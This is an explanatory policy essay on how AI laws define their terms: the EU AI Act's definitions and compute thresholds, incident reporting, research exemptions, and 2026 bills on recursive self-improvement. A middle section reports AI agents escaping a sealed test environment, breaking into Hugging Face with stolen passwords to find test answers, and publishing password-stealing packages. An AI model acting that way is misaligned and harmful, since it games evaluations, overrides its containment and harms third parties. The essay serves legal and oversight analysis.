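Laws on artificial intelligence are much younger than embryo law or export controls, but several of their definitions are already out of date. The US Congress first defined AI in a statute in 2018. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) traces most later definitions to four originals, which drafters copy from law to law, often without noticing their assumptions.

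### The EU's list of techniques

The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 defined an AI system as software that was developed with the "techniques and approaches listed in Annex I" and could produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The annex listed machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data; logical and knowledge-based methods; and statistical, search and optimisation methods. Read literally, the statistical part covered a spreadsheet that forecasts sales by fitting a line to last year's figures.

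Most duties then depended on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use its provider had in mind. A program for sorting job applications was "high-risk" and carried many obligations, while a spam filter had almost none.

General-purpose models did not fit this scheme. Such a model learns from an enormous amount of text and can then do many different jobs, such as writing code and offering medical advice (Teichmann, *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*). These models use machine learning, so the list of techniques covered them, but they have no particular intended purpose. If a company had bought access to one and turned it into a tool for sorting job applications, the company would have been responsible under the draft for training data it had never seen. The developer who chose the data could have said that it intended no such use.

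The draft let the Commission update the annex's list of techniques by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. But adding techniques to the list would not have helped, because machine learning was already on it.

Governments began drafting provisions on general-purpose systems in late 2021. The full set of rules for models came after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*.

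The final Act of 2024 dropped the list of techniques. The European Union's *Article 3 Definitions* (2024) instead defines an AI system by what it can do, as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The EU took this definition largely from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The Act also gained a chapter that gives developers of general-purpose AI models duties regardless of how their customers use the models.

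AI agents came after the new wording. They are programs that use a model to carry out long tasks by themselves, for example by running code and using websites. The Act does not mention them, but the European Commission considers the Act's two definitions "sufficient to cover AI agents". That seems right, since an agent is normally a general-purpose model with some software around it.

The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, an American bill, defined the systems it covered by the decisions people use them to make. Adams and colleagues note that it needed no update after ChatGPT. This is only mild evidence for defining by function, because Congress never passed the bill and so nobody has had a reason to look for a way round it.

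### Counting operations

The EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models puts its strictest duties on those with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. It identifies these models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Article 51, EU AI Act* (2024) presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities". President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models above 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, also uses 10²⁶ operations to define a "frontier model".

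Training compute appeals to regulators for much the same reasons that key length appealed to export officials. A developer can calculate it before training starts, and an outsider can estimate it from the hardware. For years, using more of it also reliably produced a more capable model.

The usual estimate is six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion parameters for each. That gives

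6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

or a third of the EU threshold. The table compares it with Llama 3.1 405B, for which Meta published a figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵, and with two models that DeepSeek released in January 2025. The scores, all reported by DeepSeek, are for the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American school mathematicians.

| Model | Training compute | Multiple of the EU threshold | AIME score |
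|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.33 | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 0.35 | 79.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | about 9 × 10²³ | 0.09 | 55.5% |

The Act presumes that only the weakest of these four at mathematics is dangerous enough for its strictest rules. Newer models do far better than any of them, but the leading American developers don't publish their training compute, so a comparison of current models would have to rely on outside estimates. Comparing the models on mathematics also favors DeepSeek. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Llama scored 88.6% and R1 90.8%, which is close to a tie. Even a tie counts against the threshold, because R1 used less than a tenth of Llama's compute.

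Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, accounts for the difference between V3 and R1. DeepSeek mostly rewarded the model for correct answers. This doubled the score and, by DeepSeek's own figures, took about 5% as much processor time as training V3.

R1 also reasons when it is used, writing out a long series of steps before it answers. The EU and California thresholds exclude this computation because it happens after training. An experimental version called R1-Zero scored 71.0% when it answered each question once, and 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers, with no extra training. A customer with enough money can therefore get more capability out of a model than its developer's training compute would suggest.

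The last model in the table was made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs. DeepSeek fine-tuned a small model from Alibaba, another Chinese company, on about 800,000 examples generated by DeepSeek's own larger models. The preamble to the EU Act says that generating such examples counts towards training compute, but this adds almost nothing to the total. If the examples averaged 10,000 tokens, generating them took about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a thousandth of what had already been used to train the small model. The compute used to train the larger model doesn't count, although the ability came from that training.

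Fine-tuning by several companies in turn raises a further problem. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies another company's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If five companies each added 20%, they would double the total compute, but none of them would become responsible for the resulting model. SB 53 handles this better because it adds the compute used in later fine-tuning to that of the original training run. But it arguably also makes anyone who spends a few hundred dollars fine-tuning a very large open model a frontier developer.

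### The threshold as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of this. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that training compute should serve as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, not as the only basis for deciding what a developer has to do. The EU Act largely follows this design. The law firm WilmerHale (2025) explains that the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, as it could have done with R1, after considering other criteria, including the model's performance on tests and its number of users.

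Defenders can also point out that efficient techniques work on large models too. A company that applies them to the biggest training run it can afford will usually stay ahead of one that applies them to a small run, and the distilled model in the table scored well below R1. Compute is a decent guide for finding the few companies at the frontier, but it gets worse each year at finding every model that could do serious harm, because last year's frontier abilities keep turning up in cheaper models.

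The weak point of the European filter is that the Commission has to find on its own any model the filter misses. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the threshold, but they have no such duty for models below it.

Under California's SB 53, a model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations is not a frontier model, however capable it is, and no official can designate it as one. The Institute for Law & AI expects models below that threshold to surpass today's most capable models soon. It also notes that public data is not enough to determine whether the unreleased OpenAI model mainly responsible for a break-in in July 2026 was above the threshold.

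The thresholds can also cover too much, which was the main problem with key-length limits. By the middle of 2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵, too many for that threshold to still distinguish the most advanced.

### Agents that left the test environment

That break-in exposed a different assumption, that an AI model can do serious harm only after its developer releases it. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed environment during a cybersecurity test. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the models used previously unknown software flaws and stolen passwords to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and look for the test answers. The Institute for Law & AI says roughly 1,200 agents were involved, 700 of which joined the attack. Anthropic then reported that its models had entered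 three organisations' systems during testing. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google said in September that a Gemini model had done the same to three companies.

The EU Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. But draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) quotes the definition as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system", with no mention of models. Legislators wrote it for systems and did not adapt it when they added the chapter on models. The incident must also lead to one of four results:

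- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Institute for Law & AI thinks harm to property is the only category of serious incident that plausibly fits the Hugging Face break-in, but lawyers have tended to read "property" as physical objects. On that reading, a large cyberattack that damages no equipment is not a serious incident.

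The Commission had tried to fix this a year earlier. Its 2025 guidelines count "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, has similar wording. The guidelines give the example of a model copying itself out of a secure environment, so they seem to cover breaches carried out by a model as well as attacks on it.

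This is a reasonable purposive interpretation by a regulator, because the duty exists so that the AI Office learns of dangers it cannot see for itself. But neither document binds a court. A court would also have less room to interpret the closed list of four results than the House of Lords had with the words "where fertilisation is complete", since no ordinary reading of the four results includes a harmless-looking breach. To include one, a court would probably have to hold that data and computer systems are property, which is possible but not certain.

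OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident but not one from May 2026, in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a software package registry, with hundreds of packages, some designed to steal passwords. Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI was required to report the RubyGems incident. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the unclear definition may be part of the reason OpenAI didn't.

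### Models that nobody has put on the market

The reporting duty applies only if the Act covers the model. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, notes that the Act excludes models under development in two places. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". Article 2(8) separately exempts research, testing and development before release.

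Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory to gather data on a system's intended purpose. OpenAI's test does not seem to fit that definition, even though the agent got inside Hugging Face's servers, because OpenAI meant to run the test in a sealed environment. The drafters were thinking of companies that choose to test in public, and an agent that leaves by itself fits neither the exemption nor the exception to it very well.

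Lawyers who think the Act still applies have several arguments. Seven months before OpenAI's disclosure, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) set out four readings that would cover models a company uses only internally, along with the objections to them. The most direct support comes from the Act's preamble. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model counts as placed on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Purely internal uses are exempt, unless the model has systemic risk. But the Act defines "putting into service" as supply for use in the Union, and OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their testing in America.

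The Commission also says that a developer's duties for a model run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". That works for a model that eventually goes on sale in Europe, because the duties can then cover its earlier development. It is harder to apply to a model that is never sold there. OpenAI has said that it did not intend to release the internal model that played the main role in the break-in.

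The Commission has an easier route in this case because the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, became publicly available on 9 July, while the incident was under way and before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The Act's definition covers an incident that a system causes "directly or indirectly", so Sol's part may bring the whole event within it. If only the internal model had taken part, the Commission would have had to win the argument about market placement.

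Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the AI Act is "product legislation", built around the moment of sale. The 1990 Act was similarly built around fertilisation, and each law missed a case in which the event it was built around did not occur. The German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky, who helped negotiate the AI Act, told MLex (2026) that the risk "materializes with technological availability" and that the Act would need updating if the exemption covered these incidents.

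### What the Commission has done

The Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began two days later, and Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was hiring 38 more people. By early September it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies. It told MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Lagodinsky replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty", and he has a point, because a developer has to know before the test whether the Act applies.

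OpenAI and Anthropic handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 9 October the European Commission also convened its scientific panel to discuss loss of control and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. They would examine whether the companies failed to assess risks during internal research. As of 6 December, the Commission was still studying the companies' replies, and no court had ruled on the exemption.

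Experts disagree about whether the AI Office can keep a model off the European market. Barry Scannell, an Irish technology lawyer, told MLex that it can only impose fines. Brando Benifei, the Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, told Soares that it can restrict or recall a dangerous model. The Act's text supports Benifei, though the Commission enforces such measures by making a request and fining a company up to 3% of its yearly sales if it refuses. A recall also does little about a model that was never put on the market.

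California's SB 53 has a similar problem. It requires reports of "critical safety incidents", but an agent that escapes and hacks another company may not count as one. Three of the law's four categories require physical harm or, in one case, a billion dollars of damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", and a developer can easily doubt that a deception shows this.

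### Who can change the wording

These laws differ a good deal in who may repair them.

| Definition | Who can change it | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| List of techniques in the EU's 2021 draft | The Commission, by delegated act | Legislators deleted the list before the Act took effect |
| EU compute threshold | The Commission, by delegated act | Apparently still at its original 10²⁵ |
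| Compute threshold in the US order | The Commerce Department | The president revoked the order before the department finished its rules |
| EU definition of a serious incident | The Parliament and member states | Unchanged, though the Commission has stretched it through guidelines |
| "Frontier model" in SB 53 | The California legislature, after yearly advice from the state's Department of Technology | First advice due by 1 January 2027 |
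| "Critical safety incident" in SB 53 | The California legislature | The governor has ordered officials to recommend changes |

The Commission's power to change the EU threshold addresses the right problem. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the number when necessary and lists "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as reasons, so its drafters expected training to become cheaper. The article also allows the Commission to supplement the threshold with benchmarks, which is useful because lowering the number would not be enough. A threshold of 3 × 10²⁴ would cover R1 but still miss the distilled model, and it would also cover many older models that are weaker than either.

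The Commission has no such power over the research exemption or the definition of a serious incident. The first major amendment to the Act came into force in July 2026, but legislators had settled its text before OpenAI's disclosure.

For California, the Institute for Law & AI recommends requiring reports of events that a developer can observe, such as a model getting around its developer's controls, whether or not anyone is hurt. It also recommends letting the state's emergency services office add new categories by regulation, and tying the duty to the developer instead of the model. A frontier company would then have to report an incident involving any of its general-purpose models, including small ones and ones still in training. A company would still have to train one model with more than 10²⁶ operations to count as a frontier developer.

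## Legal definitions of AI self-improvement tested against current practice

In June 2026 Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic warned that recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a more capable one, was much closer than people had expected. Isidore (2026), in *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control*, reports Clark's complaint that he had a gas pedal but no brake. The next month more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. By early December, members of Congress and the California legislature had introduced or announced at least six bills on the subject, but none had become law.

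The people drafting these bills are better placed than the drafters of the 1990 Act, because AI companies already practise several partial forms of self-improvement. Anyone can test a proposed definition against those practices before it becomes law.

### What the bills would cover

Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced the mildest proposal in late August. Under their bill, the *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would track the ability of AI systems to "autonomously facilitate or conduct" AI research or development. Whenever NIST agreed with a developer to test a frontier system before release, it would have to test for that ability. The agreement would also have to let NIST ask how much the developer had used AI to build the system, including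 how much of that use happened "without human review".

The bill has no penalties, and no company has to sign such an agreement. It only bars NIST's director from signing one without these terms, so if a company refuses to answer the questions, the government loses its chance to test the model. The testing also happens before release, so NIST might never test a model that a company keeps for its own use. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, notes that the most advanced systems at the largest labs are not always the ones the public sees. The disclosure clause helps a little, because a company explaining how it built a public model may have to describe what its internal models contributed.

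Representative Ro Khanna planned a much stronger measure. *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (Stan, 2026) relays a summary he gave to CNBC. Until federal safeguards exist and a new agency gives its approval, his bill would ban models that "recursively self-improve". The ban would also cover any model that alters its main goals, or its containment or shutdown systems, without human direction. Employees who disabled safeguards or knowingly deployed an unauthorised system would face criminal penalties.

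*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, targets superintelligence and covers self-improvement indirectly. It defines superintelligence partly as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had its rules in place, and violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to deceive humans and the capacity of a system to modify its own functions. Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that British lawmakers also want to ban superintelligent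 AI.

California legislators introduced a package of AI bills on 7 December, the first day of the new session (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026). According to Mowshowitz's commentary on two of them, *RTFB* (2026), AB 1 would add recursive self-improvement to the catastrophic risks covered by SB 53, the state's existing law on frontier models. It would also place evaluators inside the companies and lower the law's training-compute threshold to 10²⁵ operations. A bill from Senator Jerry McNerney, apparently SB 11, would temporarily pause the development of recursive self-improvement.

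| Proposal | What it targets | Defining feature | Consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | The ability to "autonomously facilitate or conduct" AI research or development | Capacity | Testing and disclosure | H.R. 10180, introduced in August 2026 |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Models that recursively self-improve, or change their own objectives or controls | Method | Ban until an agency approves | Planned as of 29 September |
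| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Human-level or better systems, and systems able to modify their own functions | Capacity | Ban, with up to 20 years in prison | Unveiled on 23 September, then unnumbered |
| California AB 1 | Recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk | Method | Stricter duties under SB 53 | Introduced on 7 December |
| California SB 27 | AI models building future AI models | Method and quantity | Monthly reports and limits on computing power | Introduced on 7 December |
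| California SB 11 | Development of recursive self-improvement | Method | Temporary pause | Introduced on 7 December |

Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would require frontier developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between safety research and making models more capable. Independent evaluators would check the reports, according to White in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. The state's emergency services office could then limit the share of computing power that goes into self-improvement, restrict the use of AI to automate AI research, or make a company wait before using a new model internally. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) adds that the caps would apply to the five fastest-moving labs and that the office would adjust them every quarter.

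A rule that selects companies by rank, as "the five fastest" does, can't go out of date the way a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations can. But it exempts a sixth company that is almost as fast, and it still covers five companies if the whole industry slows down.

A cap on the share of computing power also has to be adjusted often. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and may use 20% of them for automated research. If it doubles its chips, it may use 40,000 instead of 20,000. If its next model also gets twice as much research out of each chip, the company can do four times as much research under the same cap. Export officials had the same problem with encryption key length and took years to respond. Adjusting the cap every quarter is a credible way to avoid that delay, provided the office can measure how productive the research has become. Some of the research in the reports will also be hard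 to classify, since an experiment that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may count as safety research and also make the model more useful.

Mowshowitz endorses SB 27, though he writes that a year earlier he would have worried too much that it would be implemented badly. He also reports that Roon, a well-known pseudonymous commentator on AI, supports other parts of the bill but has doubts about its fractional caps on computing power.

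### How developers describe self-improvement

Anthropic's June warning described a more advanced stage than most of these bills do. Favaro and Clark wrote about "full recursive self-improvement", in which systems are "capable of fully building their own successors", a description that excludes a system that does nine-tenths of the work.

Developers have also written definitions into their safety frameworks, policies that promise extra precautions once a model reaches a given level of ability. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 had a single threshold for AI research, which a model crossed if it could either fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher or dramatically speed up progress. A dramatic speed-up meant fitting two average years of progress, based on 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic measured progress by effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms,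 and estimated that it had grown about 35-fold a year. The threshold was therefore roughly a thousandfold increase in one year (35² = 1,225). In March 2025 Anthropic split this into two thresholds, one for replacing an entry-level researcher and one for doubling the speed of progress.

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, covered AI research under model autonomy. One way for a model to reach the top level was to do AI research entirely by itself, for example by finding and confirming a way to halve the computation a task needed. The April 2025 version added a category called AI self-improvement. A model reached its "High" level if it helped OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The "Critical" level required either a superhuman AI research scientist or a pace of development, sustained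 for several months, that produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework gave tripling the pace of algorithmic progress as an example of its lower level for AI research. By 2025, the framework had one threshold for AI development substantially faster than in the past, and another for a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI algorithms, at about the same cost.

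All three companies made these changes while their models were getting better at research. OpenAI's change raised the top level, since halving the computation once is a much smaller achievement than a fivefold speed-up that lasts for months. In 2023 nobody had much experience with AI research assistants, and a better informed definition is worth having, so the change does not prove that OpenAI was trying to avoid reaching its own threshold. But a company can rewrite its threshold whenever it likes, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it has learned something or found the old wording inconvenient.

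### Six practices

The six practices below range from the centre of what worries the bills' sponsors to something that hardly anybody wants to regulate.

1. **Approved code.** AI writes most of the code for training a new model, and staff approve each change before the company uses it. Whitesides's office reports that the largest labs increasingly use their own systems to write code and run experiments.
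2. **Data or grading.** A model writes its successor's training examples or marks its answers. DeepSeek made its distilled models in much this way.
3. **Tools and memory.** An agent rewrites its own tools, notes or instructions, but its weights (the adjustable numbers set by training) stay the same. A coding agent might notice that a certain test often fails and add a reminder to a file that it reads at the start of every session.
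4. **Continued learning.** A model's weights keep changing after release as people use it. Some spam filters and shopping recommendations have worked this way for years.
5. **Chips or compilers.** AI designs a faster chip, or improves a compiler, the program that translates source code into a computer's instructions. In 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, an agent running on its Gemini models, had sped up a calculation used in training Gemini and so cut the training time by 1%.
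6. **Older tuning.** A program tries many settings for a model and keeps the ones that work best. Engineers did this long before 2020, and in 2016 two Google researchers trained one neural network to propose designs for others.

If the purpose is to stop AI development from advancing faster than people can control it, a definition should cover the first two practices, and the fifth if its effects become large, but it need not cover the sixth. Tools, memory and continued learning are harder to judge. Most examples are trivial, but a very capable agent that could rewrite its own instructions might change its behaviour in ways nobody had tested.

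The table applies each definition to each practice. For the federal bans, it uses the sponsors' public descriptions. California's bills appear twice because press accounts describe their target in two ways. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) describes it as the process by which AI models build future AI models, while Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) describes it as AI that can improve itself "without human intervention". The table also includes an academic definition from Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* (2026), an analysis of company directors' duties. It defines recursive self-improvement as a system changing "the mechanisms by which it improves itself" in a way that carries forward.

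| Definition | Approved code | Data or grading | Tools and memory | Continued learning | Chips or compilers | Older tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring Act, ability test | Unclear | Caught | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Missed |
| Monitoring Act, disclosure | Caught | Caught | Unclear | Missed | Unclear | Unclear |
| Khanna: recursively self-improves | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Missed |
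| Sanders and Casar: can modify its own functions | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| California: AI models build future models | Caught | Caught | Missed | Unclear | Missed | Unclear |
| California: improves itself without human intervention | Missed | Unclear | Caught | Caught | Missed | Unclear |
| Stanford: changes how it improves | Unclear | Unclear | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
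| Developers: full automation | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Developers: faster progress | If large enough | If large enough | If large enough | If large enough | If large enough | Missed |

The row for full automation covers Anthropic's June description and the thresholds about replacing researchers. None of the practices meets this definition, because each automates only part of the job. The definition may suit a company deciding when to take its most expensive precautions, but a law that used it would not cover any of the steps toward full automation.

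The thresholds for faster progress come closest to the stated purpose, because they depend on the result regardless of who or what produced it. They exclude older tuning, since its benefits are already part of the past rate of progress. But they are hard to apply, because a company has to measure how much faster it is moving and how much of the gain came from AI, when it may also have hired more people and bought more chips. By the time it has several months of evidence, the speed-up has already happened.

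The Monitoring Act's disclosure clause does nearly as well. It covers any use of AI "to facilitate or conduct" work on the system that NIST is testing, whether or not people supervised it. It may even cover older tuning programs, because a 2020 federal statute defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that humans set, and a program that predicts which settings will work best arguably fits. This doubt does little harm here, since at most a company would have to mention the program in an answer to NIST, but it would matter much more in a bill that carried prison sentences.

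### The trouble with "itself"

The Sanders and Casar test misclassifies the two central practices because of the words "its own". A model that writes the training code for a more capable model changes that model's functions, not its own, so the test excludes the building of successors, which is the core idea of recursive self-improvement. The test also wrongly covers a coding agent that adds a reminder to its notes.

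The 1990 Act's ban on cloning failed in much the same way, because its drafters described a closely related procedure instead of the one that mattered.

A court might still apply the AI test by treating a model and its successor as one system, especially if the company sells both under the same name. But American courts keep closer to a statute's literal words than British courts do, and they traditionally resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. That makes such a broad reading hard to justify when the offence carries a 20-year sentence.

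The test also covers too much. Read literally, it would ban a shopping site's recommendation system that updates itself from customers' clicks, unless the bill limits the ban to advanced systems. The neighbouring test, a capacity to deceive humans, would cover almost any chatbot that can write a convincing lie. The gap over successors would matter little at first, because the pause on advanced development would stop most of that work anyway. It would matter more once the new regulator started to approve projects and companies needed to know what remained forbidden.

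Khanna's phrase, "recursively self-improve", at least has an established use among AI researchers, which includes improving a successor. But it is hard to decide when the recursion starts. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini and made Gemini's training 1% faster, so a Gemini that is slightly cheaper to train can power the next AlphaEvolve. This is a weak loop, but the bill's summary sets no minimum size. Older tuning programs fall outside the definition because they do not get better at tuning.

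Stanford Law School, by contrast, treats an agent that checks its results and revises its plans as merely correcting its behaviour, as long as human engineers fix its architecture, training rules and learning procedures. This definition sensibly excludes the agent with its notes, but it would also exclude a model that learns continually under a fixed rule, however capable the model became.

### Working alone

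The wording on human involvement causes the most trouble, partly because the sponsors use several versions interchangeably. Whitesides's June amendment to another bill, H.R. 9363, refers to "autonomous artificial intelligence research and development" (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute*, 2026). His August bill uses "autonomously facilitate or conduct" in one clause and "without human review" in another. The Office of Rep. Pat Harrigan's *Congressman Pat Harrigan Co-Leads Bipartisan Bill to Track Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes the same bill as concerned with AI research with "limited human involvement".

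Suppose an engineer gives an agent a goal on Friday evening. Over the weekend the agent designs and runs 200 experiments, and on Monday the engineer reads a report on the results and approves the best one. Human involvement was certainly limited, but the engineer did review the work. Whether the agent acted autonomously depends on whether one considers only the weekend or the whole period from Friday to Monday. If a second AI system wrote the report, it is doubtful that the engineer reviewed the experiments at all.

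Human review can also shrink without disappearing. Suppose 20 engineers approve 2,000 AI-written changes a day. In an eight-hour day, each engineer reviews 100 changes and has just under five minutes for each. If the AI writes ten times as many changes and the company hires no more engineers, each engineer has less than 30 seconds per change. A person still approves every change, so a law limited to AI that improves itself without human intervention does not apply in either case.

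The speed of development follows a similar pattern. Suppose AI takes over a share *a* of the work on a new model and does it in almost no time, while people do the rest at their usual pace. The project then goes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − *a*).

By this formula, AI research goes ten times as fast at 90% automation and a hundred times as fast at 99%. Real gains would be much smaller, because experiments still need computing time, but the formula shows that a test of complete autonomy applies only at 100%, after nearly all of the acceleration that worries the sponsors has taken place.

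The most important current technique is not completely autonomous, though some very old and harmless ones are. A tuning script from 2015, for example, can run all night unattended.

This looks much like "fertilisation" in 1990, which described how drafters expected every embryo to start. "Autonomously" may have entered the AI bills because writers long imagined a program that rewrites itself while its makers watch. So far, self-improvement has happened at companies with thousands of staff, managers and approval procedures. A court could decide that "autonomously" covers work that people approve only nominally, as the House of Lords decided that "fertilisation" only set a starting time, but a developer planning next month's research could not rely on either reading.

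This problem affects the Monitoring Act less than its sponsors' descriptions of it. The Act's definition depends on what a model can do, which NIST can test without the company's reviewers. The definition also uses the word "facilitate", which presumably covers a system that helps people do research. The table therefore lists approved code as "Unclear", though it might have been "Missed" if the Act had said only "conduct".

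### Human control as the purpose

The comparison with fertilisation has a serious weakness, because the sponsors of the AI bills want to protect human involvement, while nobody in 1990 wanted to protect fertilisation for its own sake. Two of the bills have human control in their titles. Whitesides explained that "small glitches can snowball" when machines train machines with no human "in the driver's seat". Becker told reporters he feared growth in capabilities that would "blow through our ability to control it".

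On this view, the definition includes "without human involvement" because the lack of human involvement is the danger. If people in a laboratory understand and decide each step, they are doing ordinary engineering with good tools, and the law is right to leave them alone. A company that kept more people in charge of its research to stay outside an AI law would still be serving the law's purpose, unlike a scientist who avoided the 1990 Act by using CNR.

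That is a good reason to care about human involvement, but a weaker reason to let it decide what the law covers, because people can be involved without being in control. The engineer with 30 seconds per change is involved in every change but controls very little. Her colleague who sets a spending limit on an overnight experiment, can stop it from home and reads the logs in the morning is barely involved, but may control it quite well. A definition that counts approvals would treat the first laboratory as safe and the second as dangerous, and the company with the first laboratory could satisfy it just by having engineers click an approval button.

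SB 27 addresses the pace of AI development as well as control over it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who spoke in support of SB 27, said that using AI to train new AI speeds up both the technology and its dangers. Even if a person approves every change, a company can release a model before anyone understands its risks. According to Focal News, the emergency services office could step in when progress was accelerating at a pace that might threaten security or the developers' ability to control their systems. This could happen even at a company with many human reviewers.

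McNerney has introduced a separate measure that would require outside evaluators to provide continuous human oversight of AI development. Human involvement would be a duty of companies already covered by the law, so a company that removed the people would break the rule, and one that added a token reviewer would still be covered.

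## Drafting a self-improvement clause that can absorb an unforeseen technique

Most of the definitions in the AI bills and company policies of 2026 either miss a practice that worries their sponsors or cover something trivial. Better forecasting would help only a little, because nobody can describe a technique before it is invented. A drafter can instead combine several drafting devices, so a technique that escapes one may still fall under another.

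### Eight drafting devices

| Device | What it does | What it costs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Tells judges and officials what the definition is for | A broad purpose can justify covering far too much | The House of Lords had to work out the 1990 Act's purpose from its text and history |
| Definition by result | Covers any method that produces the result | Companies may have to guess what counts | Rivest's chaffing would probably meet the "data confidentiality" test |
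| Catch-all for other processes | Covers methods that nobody has listed | Covers harmless things as well | Australia's catch-all covered iBlastoids, which nobody had made when its drafters wrote it |
| Named inclusions and exclusions | Settle the known cases | Go out of date, and can narrow the general words beside them | Naming Kyber removed doubt about it, but the same list names SIKE, which researchers have broken |
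| Update power with limits | Lets officials change the definition without a new Act | Moves decisions away from legislators, and officials may not use it | No minister had used section 1(6) by May 2024, over 14 years after it took effect |
| Scheduled review | Puts the definition on somebody's agenda | Takes time, and reviewers may overlook the gap | Wassenaar's members met every year for two decades before they added post-quantum methods |
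| Duty to ask the regulator | Brings doubtful cases to light early | Delays work and requires expert officials | Monash asked about iBlastoids and had an answer in about four months |
| Short temporary stop | Keeps the work from outrunning the decision | Costs time even when the work is harmless | Monash agreed to pause in July 2020 and waited over two years for a licence |

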